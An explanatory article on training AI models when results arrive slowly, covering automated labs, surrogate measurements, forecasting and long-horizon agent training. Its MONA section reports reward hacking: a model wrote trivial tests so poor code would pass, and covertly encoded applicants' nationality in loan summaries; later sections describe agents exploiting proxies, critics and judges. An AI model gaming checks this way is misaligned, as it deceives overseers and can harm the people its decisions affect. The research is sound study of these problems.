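The insulin trial could be small because every patient supplied five days of blood sugar readings. A trial of the vasopressin rule would have to be larger because it would get only one survival result from each patient. About 41% of the patients at the 227 hospitals died. A trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 36% at the usual 5% significance level. That is large for an intensive care trial, and it would test only one fixed rule. If the rule failed, its replacement would need another trial.

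## Can laboratory experiments serve as training attempts?

Unlike a hospital, a chemistry laboratory can repeat its experiments and try unpromising conditions, because most failed reactions harm nobody. But it can run far fewer experiments than a model can make attempts at a coding exercise. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

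### What a laboratory can afford

Radical AI, a New York company, can make and analyse more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). At 25 a day, the 1,024 attempts in one update of the illustrative training run would take 41 days, and all 512,000 would take 56 years.

Biochemical reactions are easier to run side by side. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that an automated laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The illustrative run would take seven years at that rate. Each reaction had a volume of 20 microlitres and usually took 20 hours. The best earlier recipe cost $1,676 per litre, so the ingredients for a reaction of that size would cost about 3 cents, excluding plates and machine time.

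Part of the experimental budget goes to reducing measurement error. At first, the standard deviation between repeats of the same mixture was often over 40% of their average. The laboratory changed some of its stock solutions, which lowered the typical figure to 17%. It also tested each mixture four times, which halves the random error of the average but uses four times as much material.

### Bayesian optimisation

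*Bayesian optimisation* is a standard way to choose experiments when only a few are affordable. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model to the results so far. For any settings, the model predicts the result and estimates its own uncertainty.
2. Score each possible experiment, giving credit for a high prediction and for high uncertainty.
3. Run the experiment with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

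Suppose a chemist wants the temperature that gives the highest yield. Before any experiment, the model predicts a yield of 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 points. It assumes that yields have a correlation of 0.61 at temperatures 20 °C apart and 0.14 at temperatures 40 °C apart, and that measurements have an error of 5 points. The first two experiments give yields of 40% at 40 °C and 60% at 80 °C. The table shows the model's predictions. The score is the predicted yield plus one standard deviation.

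| Temperature | Prediction after two experiments | Score | Prediction after a third, at 100 °C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 41 ± 5 | 46 | 41 ± 5 | 46 |
| 60 °C | 50 ± 12 | 62 | 47 ± 12 | 59 |
| 80 °C | 59 ± 5 | 64 | 60 ± 5 | 65 |
| 100 °C | 56 ± 16 | 72 | 69 ± 5 | 74 |
| 120 °C | 51 ± 20 | 71 | 62 ± 15 | 77 |

The predicted yield is highest at 80 °C, but the chemist tries 100 °C because the yield there could be much higher. It is 70%, which also raises the prediction for 120 °C, so the chemist tries that next. The cooling agent at Trane's two sites likewise chose actions for how good their results could be in 5% of its decisions.

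A laboratory that runs many reactions at once has to choose them all before it sees any results. If it always picked the highest score, it would fill the plate with reactions at 100 °C. One remedy is to pretend that the first choice has already given its predicted result, 56%. The uncertainty at 100 °C then falls to 5 points, and the next choice is 120 °C, with a score of 66. Large batches save time, but the later choices in a batch are made with less information than if the reactions were run one at a time.

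Bayesian optimisation suits tasks where the settings are chosen once, such as a temperature and concentrations that stay fixed during the reaction. The result can be attributed to that single choice, so credit doesn't have to be divided among a series of actions. Old results also stay useful because the model describes the reaction rather than a changing policy.

Reinforcement learning is more useful when later decisions depend on earlier results. A policy can change the next step of a synthesis if the mixture unexpectedly turns cloudy, which none of the roughly 9.8 million fixed recipes for a synthesis with ten stages and five options at each can do. A policy can also train on many reactions and learn how to search, whereas basic Bayesian optimisation starts afresh with each one.

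*Optimizing Chemical Reactions with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Li and Zare, 2017) was an early attempt at learning to search. Its network recorded the result of each reaction and chose the conditions for the next. In simulations and real reactions, it needed 71% fewer steps than a leading black-box optimiser, a program that uses only settings and results. A full comparison would also count the practice such a network needs beforehand, though simulated reactions can supply much of that cheaply.

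*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) applies a similar idea to genetic screens, in which researchers disable genes to find the few that affect a cell in some way. Its policy, trained to adapt to results, found these genes more effectively than general language models did. The language models did learn something from the experiments, since all of them did worse when the researchers hid earlier results. Genetic screens are convenient for training because a finished screen can be replayed, much like Amazon's demand records. If the screen covered every gene, the result of any choice is already known.

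### Language models that choose experiments

The 36,000 mixtures came from a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs the automated laboratory. The two companies wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery extracted from cells rather than inside living cells. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

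| Round | Plates | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 had no examples or earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | GPT-5 received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | GPT-5 got internet access, analysis software and a paper on the best earlier recipe; staff improved the DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | Much the same approach as in round 3 |
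| 5 | 128 | Staff ranked designs with a scoring guide by human experts |

These rounds total 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for the project as a whole.

The best recipe produced a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 calculated from another group's published results. It made 27% more protein per litre and cost about 23% less per litre. Most of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA. The laboratory's standard protocol fixed both at the lower level, so GPT-5's search may have contributed little to that part of the saving.

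Results improved most in round 3, when several things changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier experiments contributed. Round 1 is better evidence that they helped, because GPT-5 found cheaper mixtures with similar yields using fewer than a quarter as many plates as in round 0. The project did not compare GPT-5 with Bayesian optimisation on the same budget, which would have shown whether a language model was the better choice.

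People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded materials, bought new ingredients and tested the best mixtures by hand in larger tubes. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design faults. In one, a unit error left only glucose and ribose in each well.

In the procedure that Smith and colleagues describe, the laboratory returned its measurements as a data file, which GPT-5 read before designing the next plates. GPT-5's weights did not change, so a copy working on another project would not have the measurements unless someone supplied the file. *LabEvolver* (2026) makes this reuse more systematic. Its laboratory agent turns experience from tasks such as pouring liquids and adjusting acidity into guidance for later tasks, also without training.

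Smith and colleagues suggest that an automated laboratory can produce enough data for reinforcement learning. If each mixture counts as an attempt, 36,000 mixtures would provide 35 updates of the size in the illustrative run, which could be enough to adjust a capable model. But if an attempt is the design of a whole plate, the six rounds provided only 480 attempts.

A second project combined OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Maria, a chemistry agent from the company Molecule.one. As R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* explains, GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant to a reaction that drug chemists find unreliable. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. As in the first project, the language model used the data by reading it, and GPT-5.4 analysed the first round before proposing the second. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists approved the experiments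 and made minor corrections, then repeated the reaction by hand for 14 pairs of starting materials, and the yield improved for 11 of them.

### Experiments as the reward

Periodic Labs plans to train its models using physical experiments. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who led post-training at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led a materials team at Google DeepMind. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* says the company aims to use feedback from the physical world as the reward for reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, a model would propose 16 recipes for a material, robots would follow each recipe and measure the resulting material, and the measurements would be the rewards in a group-relative update.

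The company argues that it needs its own laboratory because published results are a poor substitute for one. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus said on a podcast that two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and that papers omit important details and rarely report failures. Missing failures are a serious problem for reinforcement learning, since a policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. The launch statement in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) promises to collect these negative results and names new superconductors as one goal. a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs* makes a similar case, but a16z has invested in the company.

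Periodic released its first model, Neon, in September 2026. It has about a trillion parameters, and the company trained it further on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, which reveal how atoms are arranged in a material. Periodic says Neon beat GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, but Periodic designed and ran the test itself.

Laboratory measurements therefore did change Neon's weights. But interpreting a pattern is much easier to practise than deciding which material to make. Once a laboratory has recorded a pattern and established the correct reading, a model can attempt it thousands of times without further laboratory work, whereas each new recipe needs a new experiment. Further training can also mean imitating correct answers rather than learning from rewards, so Neon is not yet evidence that experimental rewards can teach a model to choose experiments.

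*WeightLoop* (2026) uses measurements to update the weights of a model that predicts scientific results in fields such as cell biology and weather forecasting. After each round of measurements, a program written with GPT-6 Astra compares them with the model's predictions and calculates a correction to the model's weights. The program recalculates the whole correction from the original model each time, using all the measurements so far, so an early mistake need not carry over. The improved model then helps to choose the next experiments. This is closer to the model-fitting step of Bayesian optimisation than to reinforcement learning, because the measurements correct predictions instead of rewarding actions.

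Another option is to reward a model with predicted results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does this for computational research, where testing one idea means training a model. A second model, with access to records of real experiments, predicts how much each idea would help. This allows far more attempts, but the first model may learn to propose ideas that the predictor overrates. The method also adds some of the predictor's own estimates to the records, which could reinforce the predictor's errors.

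### Noise and transfer

Noise is a larger problem for experimental rewards than for tests of computer code. Suppose a model proposes 16 recipes whose true yields have a standard deviation of 5%, and each measurement has an error of 17%. Real differences account for only 8% of the variance in the scores, or 26% if each recipe is measured four times. The errors average out over many groups, but a laboratory can run only a few. The problem grows as training makes the recipes more alike. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation makes it worse, because even if all 16 recipes were equally good, the division would turn measurement error into full-sized advantages.

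Picking the highest of many noisy results also exaggerates how good the winner is. Round 5 of the protein project tested 7,809 mixtures. Even if all of them had been equally good, a measurement error of 8.5% after averaging four repeats would have made the best one look about 32% better than average. Smith and colleagues' retests of their leading mixtures are therefore important. Repeats on the same plate don't remove every error, because a bad batch of cell extract affects all of them.

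Some experimental lessons carry over to new cases. The reaction in the Molecule.one project joins boronic acids to sulfonamides, and the added oxidant improved yields for 88% of the boronic acids and 83% of the sulfonamides. Results for the protein recipes were more mixed. Ginkgo tried one recipe on twelve other proteins, and a standard laboratory test clearly showed six of them. Both projects tested only whether a recipe transfers, not whether a model whose weights had been trained on one set of experiments would choose better experiments elsewhere.

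The same mixture can produce different amounts of protein in different containers. The reactions need oxygen, and less of it reaches the liquid in a small well than in a tube. The mixture with the lowest cost per gram in tubes produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre there but 0.29 on the small plates, the lowest plate yield of the six leading mixtures. Rewarding a model for yield on those plates would have taught it to rank this mixture below the other five.

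## Can an early measurement stand in for a late result?

In slow tasks, people often have to choose between a quick measurement, such as the protein project's plate yields, and the result that matters. For example, a shop can count a customer's purchases after a month but has to wait a year to find out whether the customer stays. A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement that stands in for the late result. Meta's clicks and YouTube's watch time are examples.

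### Predicting the result from past cases

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. Their method needs past cases with known final results, and new cases with only early measurements so far. From the past cases, an analyst estimates the average final result Y for people with early measurements s and background characteristics x:

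μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the *surrogate index*. The analyst calculates it for every new case and compares the averages under the new and old decisions:

effect = E[μ(S, X) | new decision] − E[μ(S, X) | old decision]

Suppose a shop gives a discount to a random half of its new customers. In its past records (the figures here are invented), a customer's chance of still buying after a year starts at 10%. It rises by 0.2 percentage points for every dollar spent in the first month, and by another 40 points if the customer bought again in the second month.

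| | Full price | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Average first-month sales | $40 | $50 |
| Customers who buy again in the second month | 50% | 35% |
| Predicted yearly retention, from first-month sales alone | 38% | 46% |
| Predicted yearly retention, from both measurements | 38% | 34% |

A shop's discount raises first-month sales by $10 but lowers repeat purchases by 15 points. The discount looks good on first-month sales alone, because past customers who spent $10 more were also 15 points more likely to buy again. With both measurements, each extra dollar of sales predicts 0.2 points more retention and each extra point of repeat purchases predicts 0.4 points more. The discount's predicted effect on retention is therefore 10 × 0.2 − 15 × 0.4 = −4 points, and the shop can stop it after two months instead of twelve.

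An index of early measurements can stand in for the final result only if the decision affects that result entirely through those measurements, a condition known as *surrogacy*. If the discount also teaches customers to wait for the next sale, retention might fall to 30%, and the index would miss the extra loss. The relationship between early and late results must also be the same in the past and new cases. Athey and colleagues show that nobody can test these conditions until some of the new cases have final results. Adding more early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible but can't guarantee it.

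A hidden confounder can also bias the index. Enthusiastic customers spend more at first and stay longer, so an index fitted to past records overestimates the benefit of persuading an indifferent customer to spend more. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change can even raise early engagement while lowering long-term retention.

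### A nine-year result after 18 months

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a lottery placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a comparison group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set these long-term results aside and tried to predict them from the first few quarters of data, using an index based on 13,725 people in three other places.

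| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Using only 18 months of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the nine-year estimate, because it ignores later ups and downs in employment that the early measurements don't predict. The average effect so far was a misleading guide to the long-run effect because the programme helped most in its early years. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, reports that companies often make a similar projection, using the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect.

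Six quarters of data were enough here, but one quarter would have given an estimate about a sixth the size of the true effect, and only the nine-year data showed how many quarters were needed. The task was also fairly easy, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which make up a sixth of it. Once the researchers accounted for those quarters, assignment to the programme no longer detectably predicted employment, which supports surrogacy, but the relationship between early and late employment differed somewhat between Riverside and the other places. Without assuming surrogacy, the six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

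*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested using the index to choose which customers to target. After the first month, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from the effects on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. Weighting early measurements by what they predict can therefore matter more than collecting them for longer.

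### Learning while the result is still arriving

Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that listeners would keep returning to. It measured success by the number of days a listener came back in the 59 days after discovering a show, so a new show had no complete results for two months. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) built a system that updates its prediction of that number as each day's listening data arrives.

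The system first learns from older shows how listening on different days is related. Suppose that listeners return to an average show on 3.4 days, including 1.0 in the first week, and that each extra 0.1 days in the first week goes with 0.3 extra days overall. A new show with 1.2 days in its first week would then have a predicted total of 4.0. If the show has few listeners, some of its good start may be luck, so the system might predict 3.7. The real model does this calculation for all 59 days together and also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.

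The system chooses a show by *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random value from the plausible range for each show's average, then recommends the show with the highest draw. A new show has a wide range and sometimes gets a high draw, so the system tries it. As results arrive, the range narrows and the system stops recommending poor shows.

McDonald and colleagues tested this on recorded listening for 200 new shows. With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation between shows, and a month explained 95%. They then simulated 180 days of recommendations. A system that waited for complete results had almost no information to choose with for two months. Another system, which rated shows only by whether listeners came back the next day, did about as well as the new method for a month, then settled on a few mediocre shows. The new method's choices were nearly as good as those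 of a hypothetical system that had all 59 days of data immediately.

This speed depends on having complete histories from similar shows. In later simulations in *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), the method did about as badly as waiting for the final result when it had not first learned from older shows. A company launching its first product would have no such records.

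Spotify also ran a two-month A/B test on hundreds of millions of users. The control was the existing system, which learned only from complete 60-day results. For recently released shows, the new system increased discoveries per recommendation by nearly 30%, and listening days over the next 60 days by more than 50%. Across all shows in that part of the app, listening days rose by 7%, while discoveries fell slightly. The test version ranked shows by their average prediction and did not explore deliberately, so the gains come from using partial results rather than from Thompson sampling. Spotify has since adopted the method for recommending podcasts to all users.

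### Replaying questions with known answers

A model that forecasts elections or company results may wait months to learn whether it was right. Developers can avoid the wait by asking it about past events while hiding everything that happened after a chosen date. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. They used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting market on real events, and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model then stated a probability p and received the reward

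−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% loses 0.16 on average and a forecast of 100% loses 0.20, so honest forecasts do best.

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation undermines this reward. Suppose two attempts give forecasts of 80% and 100% for an event whose true probability is 80%. The 100% forecast scores better by 0.04 if the event happens and worse by 0.36 if it doesn't. The division makes both gaps the same size, so training favours the 100% forecast because it scores better four times out of five. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

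The researchers tested the trained model on 1,265 later questions. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², and calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. Lower is better for both.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
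| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a leading model at the time, though part of its advantage may have come from combining seven forecasts. Market prices were still much more accurate.

These results would mean little if information about the outcome had reached the model. This problem, called *leakage*, can happen in several ways:

- **The model's training text.** A model may have read about the event during pre-training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore took its past questions from after the models' knowledge cut-off.
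- **Search results.** A news article may carry the wrong date. Turtel and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 look for later information in the headlines, and removed affected questions from the test.
- **The choice of questions.** Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in June, and one asks whether a minister will resign by December. It can only have resolved already if the minister did resign, so the model could learn to answer yes. The test used only questions with an original closing date before the data were collected.
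- **Learning from later events.** A model trained on an event in May has an unfair advantage when it forecasts from an earlier date. All the test forecasts therefore had dates after the last training question had resolved.

Turtel and colleagues applied these checks most strictly to the test questions, so some training questions may still have leaked. They also trained on each question only once, because on a second pass the model had effectively learned the answer. A resolved question therefore can't be reused many times, as a coding exercise can.

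Live questions avoid most leakage because the answer doesn't exist yet, but training has to wait for the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on such questions with their real outcomes as rewards. It also notes that Turtel's model received a fixed set of headlines and never learned to search for information. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* shortened the wait by using current market prices as targets, and found this more effective than training on resolved questions. A single outcome is a noisy signal, since an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen 30% of the time. A price near 0.70 gives that probability directly, although a model trained to match prices will also learn the market's mistakes. The two experiments gave the model different sources of information, so the choice of target may not explain the whole difference in results.

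Replay works for forecasting, as it did with Amazon's demand records, because the model's prediction can't change what happened. A model could learn from old cases to predict which shops will fail, but not how a particular shop would have done under another manager.

### Approving a step before its consequences

A person who understands a task can often judge a decision before seeing its results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use such judgements as rewards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest

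immediate reward + expected future rewards

whereas MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. In a shop, an experienced buyer could score a proposed order the same day. The agent would then learn from these scores to plan ahead, without waiting for the annual profit.

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed MONA mainly to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. Some reward hacking takes several steps, with an early action making a later one look better than it is. MONA removes the incentive for this by not crediting an action with later rewards.

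In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The model earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered little, and another for code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote trivial tests and then poor code that passed. With MONA, which used the same rewards for each step, it earned less total reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate high-quality tests.

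In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected them. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

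Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When the researchers scored each loan summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, the agent again learned to encode nationality. A surrogate index also measures what follows an action, so using one as the approval could reintroduce the problem. Farquhar and colleagues allow slow, expensive sources of approval, such as prediction markets or whole research projects, as long as they judge the plan rather than its results.

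The disadvantage of MONA is that an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled expert players and later proved brilliant. An agent trained on those experts' approval would probably not have learned it. MONA also can't prevent reward hacking in a single step, such as persuading the overseer that a bad order is a good one. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems posed limited risks.

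None of their experiments was slow, and the two with language models had only two steps. Approval would be most useful on long tasks where experts can recognise good decisions before the results are known, such as routine purchasing. It would be a much weaker guide to starting a new business, because experts disagree about which ones will succeed. Developers of language-model agents also use learned critics and written scoring guides to judge unfinished work.

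### When a policy optimises the proxy

An index that is accurate on past data can still fail once an agent starts optimising it. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks to predict purchases. In the invented figures below, 99% of the company's past ads were informative and 1% were clickbait.

| Per 1,000 views | Clicks | Purchases predicted from clicks | Actual purchases |
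|---|---|---|---|
| Informative ad | 30 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Clickbait ad | 90 | 8.8 | 0.9 |

Clickbait was so rare among past ads that average predicted purchases match the actual average. An agent that maximises the prediction would switch entirely to clickbait, which would triple predicted purchases and cut actual purchases by 70%. A better optimiser makes this worse because it is more likely to find the kinds of ad for which the prediction is wrong.

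Athey and colleagues suggest also measuring something that clickbait is less likely to increase, such as time spent on the website. But an agent could then learn to send people to entertaining pages that sell nothing. Each added measurement rules out some bad strategies, and the designers have to anticipate the rest.

Measuring the late result can reveal effects that the early measurements miss. The shop could keep a random group of customers on its old policy and compare retention after a year. It would need about 2,250 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 38% to 34%, at the usual 5% significance level. It could also compare discount and full-price customers who made similar purchases in their first two months. If the discount customers stay less often, the index is missing an effect of the discount. The shop can then look for a better early measurement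 and re-estimate the index using the new results.

These checks come too late to win back the customers the shop has already lost. If the agent updates its policy every week, a yearly result also measures a policy that is 52 versions old. The shop could limit how much the policy may differ from the last version with known results, but this would slow improvement. Spotify has an easier task because every day it gets complete results for recommendations made two months earlier.

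## How are language-model agents trained on tasks that take hours?

An agent can take 12 hours to replicate a research paper, but a judge can grade its unfinished code after two hours. Developers can therefore stop an attempt early, score the work so far and train on that score. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 106 billion parameters this way.

The main test was PaperBench, a set of 20 machine-learning papers. The agent reads a paper and writes code to reproduce its main results, without looking at the original code. A language model then checks the code against a rubric, a detailed list of requirements written by the paper's authors, and gives partial credit for the parts that meet it. Such a task takes roughly ten times as much time and ten times as many turns as a typical software repair in a standard test. A turn is one message from the agent, usually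 with a command to run.

### Imitation first, then attempts with a time limit

KLong started from a model with general training in coding, mathematics and search. Liu and colleagues collected papers from three leading conferences and had an AI agent write a rubric for each, based on the paper and its official code. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet then tried to replicate the papers, and Liu and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train KLong on thousands of the better attempts.

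These attempts were too long for the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task instructions and the paper at the start of each piece. For example, if an attempt has 700 turns, the window has room for 100 of them after the instructions and paper, and neighbouring pieces share 20 turns, then the first piece covers turns 1 to 100, the second covers turns 81 to 180, and nine pieces cover the whole attempt. In every piece after the first, the model has to learn to continue the work without the earliest turns in its context window.

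Reinforcement learning followed in three stages, with time limits of two, four and six hours. At the limit, the system stopped the attempt and a judge scored the code. Liu and colleagues again split each attempt into pieces, and calculated a piece's advantage as its score minus the average score of all pieces from attempts at the same paper. Since the judge scored the code at the limit, all pieces of an attempt presumably shared one score. If so, splitting makes a long attempt fit into the context window but doesn't show which hours of work helped.

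The illustrative run's 500 rounds take 250 days with 12-hour attempts. Limiting attempts to two hours in 300 of the rounds, four hours in 100 and six hours in the other 100 cuts this to 67 days.

### How much each stage added

| Training so far | PaperBench score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| General training only | 38.63 | |
| Imitation of split attempts | 55.92 | 17.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.29 | 1.37 |
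| Four-hour limit | 58.65 | 1.36 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.59 | 3.94 |

Imitation accounted for 72% of the total gain and reinforcement learning for 28%. Imitation also lengthened the agent's average attempt from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9.

The 6.67-point gain from reinforcement learning is uncertain because scores on individual papers moved erratically. On one paper, the score went from 31 after imitation to 61, 31 and 64 in the three later stages. On another, it fell from 43 to 1 and then recovered to 36. Six of the 20 papers ended with a lower score than before reinforcement learning. Treating the 20 papers as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 13 points for the gain. The change in score from the final step, which raised the time limit from four hours to six, is too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues also report no comparison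 with a model trained for equally long under a fixed two-hour limit, so the later gains may come from additional training rather than longer attempts.

KLong scored 11 points higher than the next-best open model in the comparison, which was about ten times its size, but 7 points lower than its teacher. Reinforcement learning on papers had little effect on other tasks. The model solved 10 more of 500 software repairs, 1 more of 48 terminal tasks and 8 more of 300 security tasks.

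Liu and colleagues used a version of PaperBench that grades code without running it, so a high score means that the code seems to implement the paper, not that it reproduces the results. During training, they replaced the official judge with a cheaper one that used automatically written rubrics, which gave KLong less opportunity to learn the official judge's quirks. The two judges ranked three other models in the same order, but those models were far apart in ability. The training judge also gave GPT-5 a score 8.4 points higher than the official judge did, a larger difference than reinforcement learning made to KLong's score.

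In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that training and evaluation signals may be based on the same mistaken idea of progress. KLong's two judges are different models, but both read code and compare it with a rubric, so both could give high scores to code that only looks right.

### What the missing hours would have taught

A time limit favours work that earns credit early. Suppose an agent can approach a paper in two ways (the scores are invented). If it quickly writes a rough version of every experiment, it has 40 points after two hours and 50 after twelve. If it first builds and tests a sound foundation, it has 15 points after two hours and 70 after twelve. Training with a two-hour limit would teach it to write the rough version.

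A later training stage with a longer limit can reverse this lesson, but only if the agent still sometimes tries the careful approach. Liu and colleagues report that the model's choices became less varied during reinforcement learning, which makes a reversal less likely. They interpret this loss of variety as growing confidence.

A six-hour limit also cuts almost three hours from the model's average attempt after imitation learning. Reinforcement learning therefore gave KLong no practice at the work that comes last, such as interpreting a long experiment and correcting the code, and it had only the teacher's examples to learn from. An experiment that needs seven hours can't contribute to the reward, so training gives the agent no incentive to start one.

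The method also depends on unfinished work having some measurable value. A rubric can credit a correct data loader even if the agent never reached the main experiment. A half-finished contract negotiation produces nothing comparable to grade, and its early concessions may look like failures until the other side gives something in return.

### Waiting, overlapping and guessing

Even two-hour attempts leave expensive processors idle. Training typically uses one group of processors to generate attempts and another to update the model, and each may have to wait for the other. KLong's fixed time limit added another delay. Most attempts ended at the same moment, so the judge had to grade them all at once while the processors that generate attempts sat idle. Liu and colleagues reduced the idle time by starting the next round's attempts during grading. Any attempts still unfinished carried over into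 the following round.

Taylor and Taylor (2026), in *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a talk by the leaders of the London company General Reasoning, describe three ways to schedule training:

| Schedule | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for attempts to finish before updating | The data come from the current policy | Idle processors |
| Update while other attempts continue | Processors stay busy | Policy lag |
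| Update on a critic's estimate before the end | No wait for the final result | Errors in the critic's estimates |

*Policy lag* is the number of updates between the version of the model that produced an attempt and the current version. If training updates the model every hour, a 12-hour attempt is 12 updates old when it ends. Taylor and Taylor say in a talk that, in their company's experience, a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable, but they give no measurements to support this.

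If the rule holds, overlapping can make training up to eight times as fast, because the system can make eight updates during each attempt instead of one after it. The illustrative run with 12-hour attempts would then take 31 days instead of 250, but it would need to run about 8,200 attempts at once, in eight batches with staggered starting times. With three-month attempts, the same run would still take nearly 16 years.

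How well training tolerates old data probably depends on the method. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) reused each batch of attempts for several updates on AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday applications. Their 32-billion-parameter agent was trained on only 24 scenarios, with up to 40 interactions per attempt, and still beat OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points. But *Explore More, Drift Less* found that a second update from each batch lowered the score by 17.4 points on the same set of applications.

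Long attempts make old data harder to correct. Suppose a new policy makes each of 10,000 tokens 0.1% more likely than the old one did. The probability ratio for the whole attempt is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000, and an algorithm that clips large ratios would ignore the attempt. Chen and colleagues instead tried clipping each token's ratio separately. Each ratio is then only 1.001, and a large ratio on one token doesn't prevent learning from the rest. Ignoring the other tokens' ratios introduces some bias, as it does in YouTube's recommender.

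### A critic's verdict before the end

With a critic, the model can learn from an attempt that is still running. If the critic's estimate for a replication rises from 0.30 to 0.45 during the third hour, that hour's work has an advantage of 0.15, and the model can learn from it nine hours before the final grade.

Taylor and Taylor add that a critic removes the need to compare several attempts at the same task, so every attempt in a batch can be at a different task. For slow tasks, this could let an agent practise on 1,024 different projects instead of making 16 attempts at each of 64.

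But the critic's 0.15 may be wrong, and an agent can exploit a critic's errors just as it can exploit a surrogate index. If successful replications usually contain a lot of code, for example, the critic may reward longer programs until it has been trained on enough finished attempts in which they score no better. That correction arrives the same day if the task takes 12 hours, but if it takes months, the policy could change many times before there is even one final result to train the critic on.

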